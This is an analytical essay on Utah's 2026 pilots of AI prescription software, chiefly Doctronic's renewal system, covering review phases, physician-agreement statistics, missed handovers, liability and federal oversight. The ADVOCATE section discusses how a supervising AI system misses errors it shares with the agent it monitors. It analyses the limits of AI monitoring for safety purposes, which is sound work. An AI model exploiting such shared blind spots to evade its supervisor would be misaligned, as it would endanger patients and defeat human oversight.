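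The smaller number, 250, leaves little evidence about off-protocol patients. If one in ten is off-protocol, physicians will check 25 such patients, spread across about 190 drugs, and could learn very little about how well the software detects, say, a failing antidepressant.

For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase, which would be much weaker than the agreement requires. At 5% to 10%, the 1,500 random reviews needed to find about 150 off-protocol patients would require 15,000 to 30,000 renewals.

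According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, not just reach 250 patients, before the second phase starts. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still checking every renewal. That puts the system at about A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and it would move to A3 in the second phase.

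### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement to 97%.

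Physicians agreed with 69% of the handovers and considered the other 31% too cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which quotes the state's data sheet, adds that the patients handed over received a telehealth appointment.

The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Per 1,000 requests | First physician's view | Counting the second physician |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals recommended | 720 | 720 |
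| Missed handovers among them | 65 | 22 |
| Cases handed over | 280 | 280 |
| Handovers that were needed | 193 | 193 |
| Needless handovers | 87 | 87 |
| Share of cases needing a physician that the software missed | 25% | 10% |

So the software missed roughly 10% to 25% of the cases that a physician should have seen, assuming that the physicians were always right and that every renewal they questioned should have been handed over. But the first physicians were asking for more information, and some of those 65 renewals may have turned out to be fine.

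The 97% figure is also generous, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Suppose instead that two physicians had reviewed every renewal, that each had questioned 9%, and that both had questioned the same 3%. Then 9% + 9% − 3% = 15% of the renewals, or 108 of the 720, would have been questioned by at least one physician. The estimate would therefore be 22 if both physicians had to object and 108 if one objection were enough.

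The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. If the software never asked the 58-year-old for a blood pressure reading, a physician might approve his renewal, and this would count as agreement. The state has started an independent review, which would be most useful if the reviewers contacted some of the patients or looked at their medical records instead of rereading the same answers.

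Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If the sample had included 250 requests, the 9% would represent about 16 questioned renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%.

Even so, the software's questions seem to identify many of the requests that should go to a physician. The first physician judged 742 of the 1,000 requests suitable for renewal, so a program that renewed everything would have matched the physicians 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the renewals Doctronic recommended. But the published percentages don't separate out patients whose drug was failing. If 50 of the 1,000 requests came from such patients, the 65 missed handovers could include all of them or none.

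The company's earlier evidence is less relevant. In its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Even when the diagnoses differed, then, the treatments must have matched at least 96% of the time. Either the definition of a match was loose, or many of these patients would have had the same treatment whatever the diagnosis. When a patient's third blood-pressure drug has failed, however, the next treatment depends on the cause.

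The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the pilot so far but is weaker evidence that the software itself is safe, because a physician had to approve each renewal. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

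Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals, given how many handovers were too cautious. The state sees less urgency and considers caution appropriate in a new system. The company should make any such change while physicians still see every case, since they would notice any rise in missed handovers. Once they review only a sample, a small increase could go undetected for months.

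### Objections from physicians

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill. Otherwise, they wrote, patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". That fairly describes what would happen to an off-protocol patient if the software kept renewing a failing drug.

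The state refused the next day. The Department of Commerce replied that a physician was approving every renewal, that the software had to hand over complex cases, and that patients still had to see a physician at regular intervals. It also kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. The reply is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the software can safely keep cases that no physician sees.

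Other groups have raised the same issue. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

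The state has since set up a working group with the board. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the state is also considering outside auditors.

The board's account of refills describes good practice, which patients don't always get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent test results. It admits that little national data exists on how thorough these reviews are. Pharmacists in Utah can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. The 58-year-old could easily get another three months of the same tablets from a busy clinic too.

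A fair comparison would send the same renewal requests to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics and count how many failing treatments each detected. The agreement doesn't require this comparison. The measure used under the agreement is how often physicians agree with the software, which doesn't show whether the software misses more failing treatments than ordinary clinics do when they handle refills.

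### Access to health records

Doctronic's main outside source is Surescripts, which shows the drugs a patient has been collecting but not how well they work. According to the memorandum, a full health record could add blood pressure over time, kidney tests, new diagnoses, hospital notes, and clinicians' concerns about missed doses. The memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease care, which the pilot covers.

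The office considered three options. It could require either access to the patient's records or a free telehealth appointment, recommend these but let patients decline both, or change nothing. It chose to recommend them, with Doctronic recording why patients decline.

One reason was the office's worry that a strict rule would shut out many of the Utah adults who have no primary care provider, 22.1% by one estimate. But under the strict option, these patients could have had the free appointment instead, so the rule would have excluded only those who declined it or couldn't manage it, probably a much smaller group.

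The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum mentions kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a health record.

Its proposals for particular drugs are more convincing. They came after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticized the list.

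| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and hand over any patient who answers yes; require a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
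| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and blood salts |

These rules are much more specific than part 3B, and an auditor could easily check whether Doctronic follows them. The required visits also protect patients who give wrong answers, since the software can't postpone a visit because someone feels well.

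But they would not help the 58-year-old. He takes hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic similar to chlorthalidone, and the memorandum proposes no visit for patients on hydrochlorothiazide. A rule could require a week of home readings before the system renews any blood-pressure drug, and a handover if the average is above target. This would catch him and many others, and it would be easy to program. Some patients don't have a monitor, so the state would have to decide whether to lend them one or send them to a pharmacy for a reading.

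### First prescriptions for acne, and other new pilots

In autumn 2026, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, go beyond renewals with an app that can write a first prescription for acne (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The app uses photos of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from treatment pathways approved in advance. It may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne is not severe.

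| Type of physician review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Review of a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's but gets less review in advance. This may be reasonable, because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a missed problem with a heart drug. But even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

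Acne patients whose first treatment fails will often need something Nolla can't provide. A patient who doesn't improve on a cream may need tablets, so the app would have to send them to a clinician. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations but, as with Doctronic, an overall agreement rate doesn't measure how well the software recognizes patients it should stop treating. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, so results for patients who return with persistent acne should take some time.

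Utah has also approved August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women. Neither pilot had started by early October. Legion Health has a separate agreement covering refills of some mental health drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's effort. Their involvement could help with the records problem if they have agreed to share blood pressure readings and test results with the software.

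The Legion pilot's handling of off-protocol patients will be worth watching, because an antidepressant refill request is a natural time to ask whether the drug is working. A symptom questionnaire would be more useful than a yes-or-no question, because the software could compare the patient's score with the previous one. A patient who still scored 22 after eight weeks could then go to a clinician.

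### Who has to review a case under the law

Federal law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, broadly, the software must advise a health professional who can check the basis for its recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. A program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy without a clinician's review would have difficulty meeting this condition. Changing from approving prescriptions in advance to sampling them later could therefore affect the product's legal status as well as its safety.

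Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, explains that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all. Utah can't settle these questions, and the FDA has not answered them in public. The agency told Politico in January that the Doctronic programme was outside its purview, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that it has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. So for now, Utah decides how much review each case gets.

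States normally decide who may prescribe. Under the Doctronic agreement, Utah will not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the software for approved renewals. It also will not discipline a clinician just for being named as the prescriber on a renewal, even if that clinician never deals with the patient. A physician's name on one of these prescriptions may therefore mean that a physician reviewed the case, or only that the pharmacy needed a name. This weakens the argument that a physician adds responsibility, at least to a licensing board.

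The agreement doesn't limit patients' right to sue. Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, has asked who would be liable if a refill harmed someone. According to Becker's, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200.

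The state's memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Both changes seem necessary to give developers a financial reason to avoid missed handovers. The company pays for a physician's time straight away when a handover is needless, but it may pay nothing for a missed handover unless the patient can recover damages.

### ADVOCATE and changes to heart medication

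ADVOCATE is a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency that funds medical research. It pays for AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, including changes to patients' medication, and for a separate system to supervise them. The developers include Atman Health and Updoc, whose systems, described earlier, combine language models with fixed rules.

This programme therefore focuses on off-protocol patients, whereas Doctronic only has to pass them on. If Doctronic misses a failing drug, the patient stays on the same treatment, but a heart-failure agent that misidentifies why a drug failed may add another and raise the patient's potassium to a dangerous level. The agent could also do more good than Doctronic by stepping up treatment for someone who would otherwise wait months to see a cardiologist.

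The supervisory system can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the agent it monitors. If the agent makes a harmful decision for 5% of off-protocol patients and the supervisor catches 90% of these, only 0.5% of those patients would receive a harmful decision. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from information missing from the record, such as a painkiller the patient never mentioned, the supervisor would miss all of that half and 10% of the rest. The rate would then be 2.5% + 0.25% = 2.75%. A second AI system reading the same incomplete record can't replace asking the patient or ordering a blood test.

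ADVOCATE's planned shadow-mode studies and randomized trials are more thorough than Utah's testing. Atman Health also plans to apply for FDA authorization. Federal regulators would therefore examine its evidence before the software changed patients' treatment on its own, which they did not do for Utah's pilots.

Shadow mode lets researchers find dangerous recommendations without exposing anyone to them. Researchers can also count how often the software would have kept a case that the clinician thought needed more investigation. But when the clinician chooses a different drug, shadow mode can't show whether the software's choice would have been better.

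Randomized trials can test whether software manages off-protocol patients as safely as physicians do, if they enroll enough of these patients. Suppose that serious harm affects 2% of off-protocol patients over three months under a physician and 4% under the software. A trial would need about 1,140 off-protocol patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If one participant in ten is off-protocol, the trial would have to enroll almost 23,000 people. A trial that enrolled only patients whose first treatment had failed would need about 2,300.
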